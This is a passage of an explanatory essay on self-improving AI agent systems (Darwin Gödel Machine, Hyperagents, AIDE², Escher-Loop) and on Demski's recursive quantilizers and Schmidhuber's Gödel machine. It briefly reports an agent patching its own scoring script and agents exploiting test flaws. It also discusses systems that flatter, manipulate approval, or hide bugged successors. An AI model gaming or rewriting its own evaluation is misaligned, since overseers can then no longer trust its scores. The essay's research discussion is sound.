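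Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions, and both did worse. In the first, the initial agent made all the edits, so the editor never improved, and the gains came early and then tapered off. The second kept no archive and replaced each working version with the next, so one bad edit made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a system that built only on its best agent would have missed this line of descent.

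Self-editing seems to help mainly by breaking fewer programs, which gives selection more candidates to choose from. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) reports that 51.3% of the agents generated for SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each of the two comparisons. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) found, across six public runs, that an edit prompted by a particular failure had no detectable extra benefit for that task, its programming language or its repository. The average edit changed the score only slightly, but agents that edited themselves produced more working children than the fixed first agent did when it edited its descendants.

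### The step the agents could not change

The agents carry out the improvements, but the system chooses them using a fixed prompt. The prompt contains the agent's code, its log, its attempted solution and the official test results, followed by an instruction to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability and write it as a request to a software engineer. The rules for keeping the archive and picking parents are also fixed.

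The design relies on the assumption that agents that are good at the task are also good at modifying themselves. This is plausible when the task is programming, since modifying their own code is also programming. But if the system selected agents for writing good poems, there would be little reason to expect them to be good at editing code.

Jenny Zhang, who led the work, took up both problems with a partly different group in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish a task agent, which carries out tasks, from a meta agent, which modifies agents. A fixed meta agent limits how the system can improve, but they argue that adding a meta-meta agent to improve it "merely shifts the issue upward" and leads to an infinite regress.

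A fixed meta agent limits which programs a system is likely to try in the hundred or so rounds that researchers can run, but by Lu's theorem it does not limit what the system can compute.

### One program for both jobs

A hyperagent combines a task agent and a meta agent in a single program that the meta agent can edit. The task agent is of order 1, and the meta agent, which changes it, is of order 2. Because the meta agent can also rewrite its own code, it is its own next level, like the Turing machine with a rule that changes every rule.

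The starting program is deliberately simple. Its task agent calls a language model once and returns the answer. The meta agent receives the location of the code, past results and the number of rounds left, and its only instruction is to modify any part of the code. The archive works much as before.

On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% (95% confidence interval 23.1% to 28.0%) over 80 rounds. They gained about as much as the earlier system did, without using a prompt written for coding.

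Zhang and colleagues then ran the system on two other tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. During the search, the agents wrote reward functions to make the robot walk forward. In the final test, they had to write a new one to make it raise its body as high as possible.

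The table gives median scores from five runs of 100 rounds each, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Paper review scores are the proportion of correct predictions.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, coding prompt | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, prompt rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
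| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Existing hand-built solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agents' judgement improved. The starting agent scored 0 because its answers were not in the required format. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so an agent can score about 0.5 just by learning the format and accepting almost every paper.

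The robot results are harder to dismiss. A reward function based only on height teaches the robot to stand tall, which scores 0.348. To jump, the robot must first crouch, which lowers its height, yet the hyperagents almost always wrote reward functions that led to jumping.

The full system significantly outperformed the version with a fixed meta agent on both tasks, but that version was a weak baseline because its meta agent usually failed even to correct the answer format in 100 rounds. The full system's lead over a stronger baseline, which used a prompt rewritten by hand, was not statistically significant. The experiments therefore support the claim that a self-editing meta agent can replace customising a prompt by hand for each task, but they don't show that it does better than a person.

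### Separating the improver from what it improved

A higher score could come from a better task agent, a better meta agent or both. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from the review and robot runs to a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The grader gives each solution one of four marks, and its score is the proportion of its marks that match an expert's.

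They stored each hyperagent as a chain of edits to the starting program. By leaving out the edits to one part, they could transfer the task agent alone or the meta agent alone. They then gave the meta agent 50 rounds to produce better graders, with its own code held fixed. The table shows the gain in test score from the initial grader to the best new one in each of five runs.

| Transferred part | Gain in each run | Median (95% interval) |
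|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 (0.00–0.13) |
| Task agent | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 (0.00–0.56) |
| Meta agent | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 (0.55–0.66) |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 (0.54–0.63) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents transferred from the older system with the customised prompt gained nothing in the median run. This is better evidence of learning to improve than the results from self-modifying networks, because the experiment tested the improver on its own and on a task that had no part in its selection.

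Some of what the meta agents learned is visible in their code. They wrote tools to record each generation's scores and a memory to store conclusions about them. In one entry they noted that generation 55 had reviewed papers accurately but too harshly, and in another that generation 66 accepted 94% of papers after an overcorrection. Later versions read these notes before making their next changes.

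How far the skill extends is uncertain for three reasons. Grading a proof resembles reviewing a paper, since both require a model to read a text and pick a label. The starting grader also scored 0 because of its answer format, so part of each gain again came from correcting the format. Finally, the comparison matches the number of rounds but not the amount of computing, so an evolved meta agent may call the language model more often within a round, subject to a time limit.

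The transferred agents also mainly provided a head start. In a longer run of 200 rounds, during which the meta agent could keep changing, hyperagents that began from the simple program reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680), and those that began from transferred agents reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720). The difference was not significant. In a separate run that started from a strong hand-built grader and a transferred meta agent, the system raised accuracy on the full set of problems from 0.561 to 0.601.

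An agent that is allowed to change its meta agent may not make useful changes to it. In the main experiment of *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), hyperagents could edit everything, but none of the changes they kept affected the meta agent. They still scored 1.433 on the Combat test. A variant built on a different agent scored 1.326 when it changed its meta agent and 1.207 when its meta agent was fixed. Self-reference helped in that comparison, but the hyperagents scored higher than both versions without keeping any change to their meta agent.

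### What the hyperagents could edit

The hyperagents could change their prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow, as well as the number and arrangement of their calls to the language model. They could not change the language model, the task data, the evaluation or the number of rounds. In the main runs, they also could not change how the system picked parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed partly to stop agents from gaming their own evaluation, and note that every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware.

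In a further experiment, they opened parent selection to change. The handwritten rule gives each agent the weight

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − m))) · 1/(1 + n)

where s is the agent's score, m is the average of the three highest scores, and n is its number of working children. Suppose m is 0.6. An agent with a score of 0.7 and three children has a weight of 0.18, and one with a score of 0.5 and no children has a weight of 0.27. The weaker agent is therefore about one and a half times as likely to become the next parent.

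The editable version began by picking parents at random. The newest agent in the archive then supplied the selection rule for each round. In every run, the agents soon wrote a variant of a well-known rule for slot-machine problems, which adds a bonus for options that have had few tries:

priority = s + c · √(ln(N + 1)/(n + 1))

Here N is the total number of children so far, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Some agents also made the system explore more when progress slowed.

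| Parent selection | Average test score on the two tasks |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Handwritten rule | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The trial shows that agents can rewrite part of the outer rule without breaking the search, but it provides no evidence that they do it better than people. The evaluation used to judge the new selection rules stayed fixed.

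Zhang and colleagues state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". In their experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. They suggest the fixed tasks and evaluation may be the reason. If so, the next step would be to let the system change the outer rule too.

### Moving the boundary

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, rather than improvement that also changes the criteria for judging it. Several systems from 2026 can change more of their own parts, but each keeps some outer rule fixed.

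*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. *Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has optimisers rewrite one another. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites an agent that does machine-learning research. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a more cautious design that opens only part of the improver's prompt to rewriting.

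| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's code | Language model, prompt that proposes improvements, tests, archive rules |
| Hyperagents | Code of the task agent and meta agent | Language model, tests, number of rounds, parent selection in the main runs |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Code of the agents, meta agent and evaluators | Labelled examples, rule for replacing evaluators, scoring and scheduling code |
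| Escher-Loop | Task programs and optimisers | Task score, rating formula, sampling rule |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Language models, private tests, selection rule, and the agent that does the rewriting in the main run |
| Robot agents | The method text in the improver's prompt | Rest of the prompt, outer loop, evaluator, final tests |

### Evaluators that evolve

Some tasks, such as writing a good scientific paper, have no answer key, so a system that evolves agents to do them can't score the agents with a fixed test. The Red Queen Gödel Machine instead uses reviewer agents, which also evolve, to judge its paper writers.

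If the reviewer keeps changing, scores are no longer comparable. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted eight of writer A's ten papers, and a stricter one later accepts five of writer B's ten. A looks better, but the stricter reviewer might have accepted only three of A's papers. The system therefore divides the search into epochs and uses one reviewer throughout each. When a new reviewer takes over, the system erases every score that depended on the old one and has the new reviewer rescore old agents when the search returns to them.

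A new reviewer takes over only if it does better on a fixed set of papers for which the real accept or reject decisions are known. The estimates of how well reviewers do can be wrong, but if each is within η of the true value, then

true score of the new reviewer ≥ true score of the old one − 2η

If the errors are at most 0.02, for example, a replacement can be worse by at most 0.04. The evaluator, which used to be outside the system, is now part of it, and these labelled papers and the comparison rule serve as the new outer rule, a fixed test of evaluators. This adds another level to the regress, which people again stop by hand.

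The comparison system uses the same search with fixed evaluators. On DeepSWE, a demanding set of programming tasks, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the share of tasks solved from 75.0% to 82.1%. This result is fairly easy to interpret because ordinary software tests determine whether the code works.

The results for writing are harder to interpret. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writer's papers on average, compared with 21.8% for the comparison system. But one reviewer accepted 5% of the evolved writer's papers and another accepted 86%, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are chosen. One of the four also came from the Red Queen system. In writing mathematical proofs, the best agent averaged 4.33 marks out of 7 and a hand-built one 4.07, each with a standard error of about 0.4. Without the system's own grader, the best agent averaged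 4.03 and the hand-built one 4.08.

Iacob and colleagues also changed the criterion itself, deciding what the evaluator should get better at. The fixed-evaluator system had produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. In the Red Queen runs, a new reviewer therefore also earned credit for rejecting AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted. The search then found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates, with 80% accuracy on the labelled papers. The rule treated all the AI-written papers as bad, although no human reviewers had read them.

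### Optimisers that rewrite optimisers

Escher-Loop has two populations. Task agents are programs that search for solutions to a mathematical problem, and optimisers are programs that write prompts for a language model to improve other programs. An optimiser o can be applied to task agents t or to other optimisers, in each case together with their scores s:

new t = o((t₁, s₁), …, (tₙ, sₙ))

new o = o((o₁, s₁), …, (oₘ, sₘ))

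Both lines use the same operation, because optimisers and task agents are both text. A fixed function scores the task agents. To score the optimisers, the system gives several of them the same task agents to improve and compares the results. Each comparison counts as a win, loss or draw and changes the optimiser's Elo rating, as used in chess. A new optimiser starts with a rating based on those of the optimisers it came from.

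The outer rule therefore consists of the task score, the rating formula and the rule that favours highly rated optimisers. An optimiser's rating depends on the task agents it produces, and no test directly measures whether it is good at rewriting optimisers. The system thus relies on skill at improving task agents as a sign of skill at improving optimisers, which is the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption applied one level up.

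Liu and colleagues tested variants on two geometric problems: how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere, and how to pack circles. The table gives the average best score with the same computing budget.

| Optimisers | Touching spheres | Circle packing |
|---|---|---|
| One, handwritten | 0.786 | 0.961 |
| Fifty, chosen by hand and fixed | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| One, the best that evolved, then fixed | 0.925 | 0.973 |
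| Evolving, with random ratings | 0.739 | 0.964 |
| Evolving, with all ratings kept equal | 0.811 | 0.969 |
| Evolving, with ratings based on results | 0.963 | 0.987 |

On the sphere problem, evolution helped most when the ratings reflected results. With equal ratings, the evolving optimisers did only slightly better than the handwritten one, and with random ratings they did worse. The outer rule therefore supplied much of the benefit. In circle packing, fifty fixed optimisers did as well as the full system, so self-reference added nothing there. On a third problem, the best evolved optimiser did worse than the handwritten one once it could no longer change.

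### Promoting an agent to improve itself

In AIDE², an inner agent works on research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target. An outer agent reads the inner agent's code and results and proposes a rewrite. The system gives each version the same budget, grades it on data the inner agent never sees, and always continues from the highest-graded version.

In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that engineers had developed over two years. On four outside benchmarks, the final version matched or beat the engineers' agent. In two further runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

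Selecting agents by grade could have favoured those that exploit flaws in tests. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this in programs that had to run fast on graphics processors. They counted cases where an agent's program looked faster in isolation but not in real use. The rate fell from 55% for the first version to 32% for the last, and was 39% for the engineers' agent.

The outer rule was less separate from the agents than the design implies. One task's private scoring script crashed whenever any test case failed, and the final version of the agent contains a patch that prevents this. The patch made the evaluation more accurate, but it also shows that an agent's rewrite could change how the system scored it. A patch that made the evaluation less accurate might have raised the agent's score without improving the agent.

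In the main run, the outer agent was the engineers' own and never changed, so the hierarchy was not closed. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tried what they call an ignition test, in which they put the version accepted at step 47 in the outer role and compared it with the engineers' agent. Both started from the same inner agent. Over three runs each, the average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The evolved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the engineers' agent after about 40, but with so few runs this difference in speed could be chance. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say a decisive comparison would cost too much.

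## One learner for feedback at every level

Systems that rewrite their own code still depend on a test that somebody has to get right. People can check one test against another, as the labelled papers do in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, but the labels may be wrong too. Abram Demski (2020), in *Learning Normativity*, describes the resulting regress for machines that are supposed to do what people want:

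1. A programmer writes down an objective. It is probably wrong somewhere, and a machine that optimises it hard will tend to end up where it is wrong.
2. The machine learns the objective from people instead. It now needs a criterion for having learned it, which may also be wrong. If the criterion is people's approval, for instance, the machine could score well by manipulating them.
3. The machine learns the criterion too. That takes a further criterion, and so on.

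Demski thinks each step helps, because people can usually give some useful guidance about the new level. But he doesn't expect any step to produce an objective that is safe to optimise fully. He therefore proposes a single learner that accepts corrections at every level.

He thinks this is possible mainly because people learn languages without a fully reliable standard. Children hear slips of the tongue, their teachers make mistakes, and nobody can state all the rules of English. Most children still learn to recognise correct usage and notice their own mistakes. In a review of the proposal, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman (2021) object that a language has no single correct usage, since journalism and fiction follow conflicting norms. That makes the target less definite, but children still learn each set of norms from fallible teachers.

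In a companion essay, *Normativity* (2020), Demski distinguishes this from the older regress of justification. He claims that people are uncertain at every level, and that a machine that learns from them has to manage that uncertainty. He is not looking for a final reason to trust the machine.

### What the learner would have to do

Demski lists nine requirements, and these four do most to shape his proposal:

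- The machine learns at every level, so no objective or criterion is beyond correction.
- Lessons from one level carry over to others. Without this, infinitely many levels would need infinitely much feedback. A preference for simple hypotheses, for example, is useful at nearly all of them.
- The machine can reinterpret feedback. It might learn that a teacher's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad".
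- People can give feedback on the whole process, including how the machine reached an answer and how it handles feedback.

An obvious design for feedback on reasoning, in which one part produces answers and a second applies people's criticisms to the first, leaves nobody able to criticise the second part. Demski returned to this problem in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), arguing that hypotheses about which hypotheses are bad are just as likely to be bad themselves.

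### Why deleting a bad hypothesis teaches so little

Solomonoff's prior might seem to be the single learner Demski wants, because the prefixes of its programs already encode guesses about other guesses. People could give it feedback on its reasoning by deleting bad programs.

Suppose programs X and Y share a prefix and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, while program Z has a different prefix and a probability of 0.5. Someone finds that X is manipulative and deletes it. The remaining probabilities have to add up to 1, so the learner divides each by 0.7, which raises Y to about 0.29 and Z to about 0.71. The branch that X and Y shared has lost weight, but only because X is gone. Y is more probable than before, although its resemblance to X is a reason to suspect it.

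Bayes' rule gives this result because the statement "X is not the right program" fits Y and Z equally well. To learn more from the deletion, the machine needs explicit hypotheses about which programs are bad. Suppose it starts with two: every program with this prefix is bad, or none is. Learning that X is bad rules out the second, so Y becomes suspect. But these hypotheses form a new level, and people need a way to correct that level too. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* adds that the error bounds for learners like Solomonoff's cover predictions of data, but not what the learner infers from feedback about hypotheses.

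A reader of that essay suggested a simpler design, in which a system logs its thoughts and one component reads the log and modifies the system, occasionally including itself. Demski pointed out a difficulty, though he did not think it would take years to overcome. If hypotheses are used to evaluate hypotheses, the credibility of one may depend on its own evaluation of itself. A single observation would then change some probabilities directly and others through these evaluations, and it is unclear how to reconcile that with Bayes' rule.

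### Optimising only partway

Demski's first attempt uses the quantilizer, a method that does not fully rely on its objective. It comes from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with relying fully on an objective, using the example of a machine that has to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

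A quantilizer needs a value function V that scores the options, a distribution S over options that is safe to sample from, and a fraction p. It ranks the options by V and picks at random from the top p of S.

Suppose S consists of 1,000 equally likely trading plans, and the one that earns the most also crashes the market. A machine that maximises earnings always picks that plan. With p = 0.1, a quantilizer picks among the best 100, so the chance of a crash is 1 in 100. In general, if S has a probability c of catastrophe,

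probability of catastrophe for the quantilizer ≤ c/p

Here c is 0.001, so the bound is 0.01. A smaller p gives better scores and a weaker guarantee. *When to use quantilization* describes Taylor's result that quantilizing achieves the highest expected score among all methods that make no option more than 1/p times as likely as under S.

### A distribution that another level leaves unchanged

A quantilizer still needs V, S and p from somewhere. In recursive quantilization, other quantilizers choose them, and still others choose the inputs to those. To merge all these levels, Demski uses one kind of object throughout. Each item is a tuple

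(V, S, p, o)

where o is the output that the user wants, such as a plan or a piece of text. V scores whole items, and S is a distribution over whole items. V therefore judges outputs, value functions and everything else an item contains. In practice, an item would have to be a compact program that can produce these four things, because a table of scores for every possible item would be far too large.

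The function Q(a, b, c) takes three items and quantilizes, using V from a, S from b and p from c, to produce a new item. Someone could build a second distribution over items by repeatedly drawing three items from a starting distribution and applying Q to them. Applying Q to three draws from the second distribution would give an item of the third, and so on. An item after five rounds depends on 3⁵ = 243 starting items.

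A distribution D is stationary if, when the three items are drawn independently from D, the item that Q produces also has distribution D. Another level of learning then does not change the distribution, so the user can draw one item from D and take its output. The fixed point is a distribution, and a single item drawn from it need not reproduce itself.

People teach the system by changing the probability they assign to each starting distribution. If an output is bad, they lower the probability of the starting distributions that tend to produce it. They can do the same for an item whose value function evaluates poorly or rates other poor value functions too highly. Items can also inspect each other's code and give low scores to anything suspicious. This would take a great deal of computation, because each update requires running a large tree of quantilizers many times.

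### Two items that each rank themselves first

A stationary distribution can leave open which item is better, as a case with only two items, A and B, shows. Each item's value function ranks that item above the other. Both items contain the same S, which gives A and B equal probability, and the same p, which is one half.

If the first item drawn is A, Q ranks A above B and keeps the top half, which is A alone. If the first item is B, Q returns B. The other two draws make no difference. So A has the same probability r in the next distribution as in the starting one, and every r from 0 to 1 gives a stationary distribution.

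Suppose A outputs an honest report and B outputs a flattering one. The user may get honest reports always, never or 37% of the time, depending only on the starting distribution. The existence of the fixed point therefore doesn't determine which values are right.

Other pairs of value functions behave differently:

| A's value function ranks first | B's value function ranks first | Probability of A after one round | Stationary values of r |
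|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | r | Every value |
| A | A | 1 | 1 |
| B | B | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 1 − r | 1/2 |

When both value functions agree, there is only one stationary distribution, and the system reaches it in one round. But they can agree on the flattering report as easily as on the honest one. In the last row, a stationary distribution exists, but the system may never reach it. Starting from r = 0.9, the probability of A alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. Demski allows for such failures and suggests handling them with formal devices, such as a limit on program size. He also expects "lots of crazy fixed points", which is why people have to steer the system by choosing its starting distribution.

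### Bad items that cover their tracks

Demski considered the lack of reinterpretable feedback the most serious failing of this version. Somebody has to translate each piece of feedback into an update about items, and that translation is fixed. If the system later learns that the ratings a teacher gives before lunch are unreliable, it cannot revise the updates it made from them. Demski concluded that the system's learning to learn was somewhat shallow.

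He also worried about the top of the tree, where harmful starting items could select successors that look harmless but contain subtle bugs, and then disappear. The table's second row shows how. Suppose the system starts with only B, and both value functions rank A first. After one round, only A remains. If A has a hidden flaw that B's value function favoured, people who inspect the stationary distribution will find no trace of B.

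They could lower B's probability directly in the starting distribution, but that would teach the system little. Feedback against an item further down the tree also counts against whatever selected it, but nothing selected B, so feedback against B affects only B. This is much like deleting one program from Solomonoff's prior.

The only solution Demski saw was to assume that the starting distribution is stationary. Feedback against a harmful item would then apply wherever the item occurred, including to the items that select it. But he had no way to find stationary distributions without running potentially harmful code.

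### A second version

Two weeks after *Normativity*, Demski published a revised model in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020). The items are now question-answering systems. A user can ask one for a value function, a safe distribution over other such systems, or the answer to an ordinary question.

People supply the first safe distribution and the first value function for judging systems. Quantilizing with these gives a new distribution of systems. Each later round draws two systems from it, takes a value function from one and a safe distribution from the other, and quantilizes with them. The ideal result is again a distribution that another round would not change. To keep the computation feasible, a model that needs less compute learns to imitate each round's distribution before the next round starts.

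All feedback goes into one pool that every round can use. The first judging function might use only explicit ratings and take them literally. Later ones could also use people's comments and the context, and might treat some ratings as mistakes. Demski wants the machine to be free to reinterpret what people say but never to reach a state where it ignores them, and these two demands are in tension. Because the literal reading shapes the first round, people can rule out any system they see ignoring feedback, as well as any system that fails to penalise ignoring it.

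However, the quantilizer's safety guarantee fails when the process is repeated. With c = 0.001 and p = 0.1, the bound on the probability of catastrophe is 0.01 after one round. If each round's result serves as the safe distribution for the next, the bound rises to 0.1 after the second round and 1 after the third, which guarantees nothing. The total risk could stay small if each round made the system much better at spotting danger. For example, if the first round added a risk of 0.01 and each later round added half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 0.02. Demski suggests an argument of this kind but does not show that systems would improve fast enough.

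Good systems may also be very rare. If only one in a million is good, a quantilizer has to keep about the top millionth to find one. The guarantee then requires catastrophic systems to be even rarer. Demski expects the opposite, since there should be many coherent value systems other than the intended one.

In a comment on his own essay, Demski proposed that each round should choose only among systems close to the current one, and that the process should stop unless the next system is clearly better. But it is hard to say which systems are close, because a small change might leave the value function almost unchanged while making it favour successors with the opposite values. By then he suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. The later essays in his series *Pointing at Normativity* turn to topics such as meaning, agency, and the relation between prediction and evidence.

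### How many levels can people teach?

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether people could supply the feedback this scheme needs. In comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he argued that people who reason about reasoning often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski replied that people didn't need to give feedback at every level, as long as the system could accept it there. Shah then asked why the system shouldn't stop at level 5 if people couldn't give feedback at level 6 or above.

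Demski's answer relies on sharing feedback between levels. If a person corrects a judgement at level 3, the correction becomes part of the pool, and later systems have to agree with it. The correction is also an example of good judgement at level 4, which covers judgements about level 3, and level 5 should approve of it. A compact system cannot store a separate rule for every level, so a change at one is likely to affect the others. Some feedback, such as a warning against manipulating people, also applies to every level from the start.

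This explains how feedback could reach high levels, but not why it would arrive in the right form. A system given the same corrections could learn to imitate people's confusion about high levels. Demski wants the system to reason as people would if they had more working memory, and he would have to teach it to do that too.

Shah also worried about the order of feedback. If early feedback determines how the system interprets later feedback, a bad start may be permanent. If order makes no difference, he argued, the system cannot consistently improve its interpretation over time. Demski replied that the system could restart training whenever it received new feedback. It would first interpret all the feedback literally, then use what it had learned to reinterpret it, and repeat the process. Order would then not matter, but the interpretation would still improve. He granted that constant restarts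 would be impractical and offered them only to prove that a system could have both properties. Shah remained unconvinced, and they left the point unresolved.

Restarting removes the effect of order, but not of an error that runs through the whole pool. If most ratings favour flattery, the literal first round will favour systems that flatter, and those systems will supply the value functions for the next round.

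Shah's broadest objection was that the requirements are stronger than necessary. A simple way of interpreting feedback may be good enough if it allows for error. Researchers often assume, for example, that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Demski replied that this model fails where mistakes are more common than correct choices, because it has to treat the most common choice as the best. Shah agreed that such a model would eventually fail, but he preferred to notice and repair failures as systems become more capable, perhaps by letting a machine act freely only in approved situations and gradually approving more.

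Their disagreement is about whether people would notice a failure in time. Shah pointed out that developers can inspect a system, test it in hypothetical situations and use earlier versions to help examine later ones. Demski worried that a system might be more capable than its developers think, which could make their tools inadequate. If Shah is right, a finite number of levels is enough, provided people can add another when they need it.

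### Feedback as communication

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, begins with reinterpretation, the requirement that Demski's first version did not meet. In *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020), he proposes that a machine should treat feedback as a message and infer why the person chose it.

In a version of his example, Alice has a red triangle, a red circle or a blue square, and Bob has to guess which. She can say only "red", "round" or "blue". If she says "red", the literal meaning leaves the triangle and the circle equally likely. But she would have said "round" for the circle, since that word fits only the circle, so Bob concludes that she has the triangle. Further rounds of reasoning about each other's reasoning change nothing.

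Wentworth writes the result as a fixed point. Let P₀ be Bob's beliefs based on the literal meaning. His final beliefs P then satisfy

P(object given message) ∝ P₀(object given message) × P(the message maximises P for that object)

The symbol ∝ means that Bob rescales the results to add up to 1. As with quantilizers, the equation may have many solutions. Suppose Alice has either a large red triangle or a large red circle and can say only "red" or "large". Alice and Bob could use "red" for the triangle and "large" for the circle, or the reverse, and both conventions satisfy the equation. Wentworth selects a solution by starting from the literal meaning and repeating the update. Here, this leaves Bob with even odds, because the literal meanings favour neither convention.

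People don't choose their words as carefully as Alice does, so a real machine would need a rough model of how they communicate. It could treat that model and its own source code as messages too. If the code contained a small bug, the machine might work out what the programmer had meant and act on that instead. Wentworth hopes any starting point close enough to the right one would lead to what people intended. But if everything is open to reinterpretation, the machine has no fixed assumptions to fall back on when the starting point isn't close enough. He also says the idea solves "basically none of the core problems of alignment", since it still needs a good enough model of people and their values.

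Demski agreed that his own model lacked any notion of people trying to communicate. But he thought communication was the wrong place to start, because starting there builds in a particular model of communication that the machine may never get beyond. He would rather work out how a system can learn at every level, then teach it about communication. Treating the source code as a message might let the machine replace the built-in model, but this seemed very difficult to him. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism and said there was essentially no theory showing that a machine could do it.

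### What the learner cannot revise

Bunthut, a commenter on *Normativity*, saw a tension in the whole project between taking a fixed point and leaving everything open to revision. Taking a fixed point requires a formal system with assumptions that the machine cannot revise. A system that could revise everything would be constrained only by the laws of physics.

Demski compared his aim to a programmable computer, whose hardware is fixed but places very few limits on the programs it can run. An approximation of Solomonoff's method also assumes little about the data, but it cannot learn to use anything other than Bayes' rule to choose between programs. Demski wants a rigid underlying learning system that can still learn any particular way of selecting hypotheses.

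That reply accepts that the learner has a fixed part but still allows learning at every level. In his first version, the fixed part includes Q and the rule that translates feedback into updates. In the second, people also supply the first judging function and safe distribution, which carry much more information about what is good than computer hardware does. Shimi and his fellow reviewers similarly warn that, with any level that accepts feedback about itself, the outcome would depend heavily on the initial prior, and that different self-examining processes need not reach the same conclusions about norms.

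## The Gödel machine and the cost of proving a change useful

Demski's scheme depends on people to notice when a new version of the system is worse than the old one. A machine might not need people for this if it had to prove that each change to itself was an improvement. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed such a machine and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. He claims that the design collapses all the levels of learning about learning into one.

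### The first program and its axioms

A Gödel machine is an ordinary computer that runs once, for T steps, in an environment that sends it inputs and rewards. Its initial program has two parts that share the computer's time. The problem solver acts on the environment and can be any existing learning method. The proof searcher looks for a proof that some rewrite of the program would be useful.

The program also contains axioms, the statements from which proofs start. They cover:

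- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- rewards and costs, for example that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1
- whatever people know about the environment, such as that it follows some computable probability distribution
- arithmetic, probability and operations on text
- the initial contents of memory, including the first program
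- the utility function u, usually the total reward that the machine can expect from now until step T

The first program therefore contains a complete description of itself, which Kleene's theorem allows.

The searcher tests small programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A proof technique can add an axiom to the current proof or apply a rule of inference to lines already in it. It cannot add arbitrary lines, so every line it produces follows from the axioms. It can also read part of the machine's memory and add the contents as a line, for example that four particular bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555. This helps because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

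### The target theorem

A proof technique also supplies a candidate program, called switchprog, that would carry out the rewrite. The machine runs switchprog only after proving a target theorem, which has the form

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

At step t₁, s(t₁) is everything in the machine's memory and Env(t₁) is the state of the environment. The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, the machine runs switchprog, and if it is 0, the machine keeps its current program and continues searching for other candidates. The inequality means that switching at t₁ has a higher expected utility than continuing to search.

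The step t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If too little time remains when the proof is ready, the machine abandons that attempt. Otherwise it sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to switchprog. The new program can overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher and the axioms, but it cannot overwrite a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

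In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a lifetime of 100 years spends 10 of them building faster hardware. Suppose it earns one unit of reward a year with its current hardware, nothing while building, and two units a year with the new hardware. It would earn 90 × 2 = 180 units by building the hardware, compared with 100 if it never changed.

That comparison does not prove the target theorem, because the right-hand side includes whatever the machine would find by searching longer. Suppose five more years of searching would produce a plan for building the same hardware in two years. Waiting would then yield 5 + 93 × 2 = 191 units, so the target theorem for the ten-year plan is false.

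### Why a proved change is worth making now

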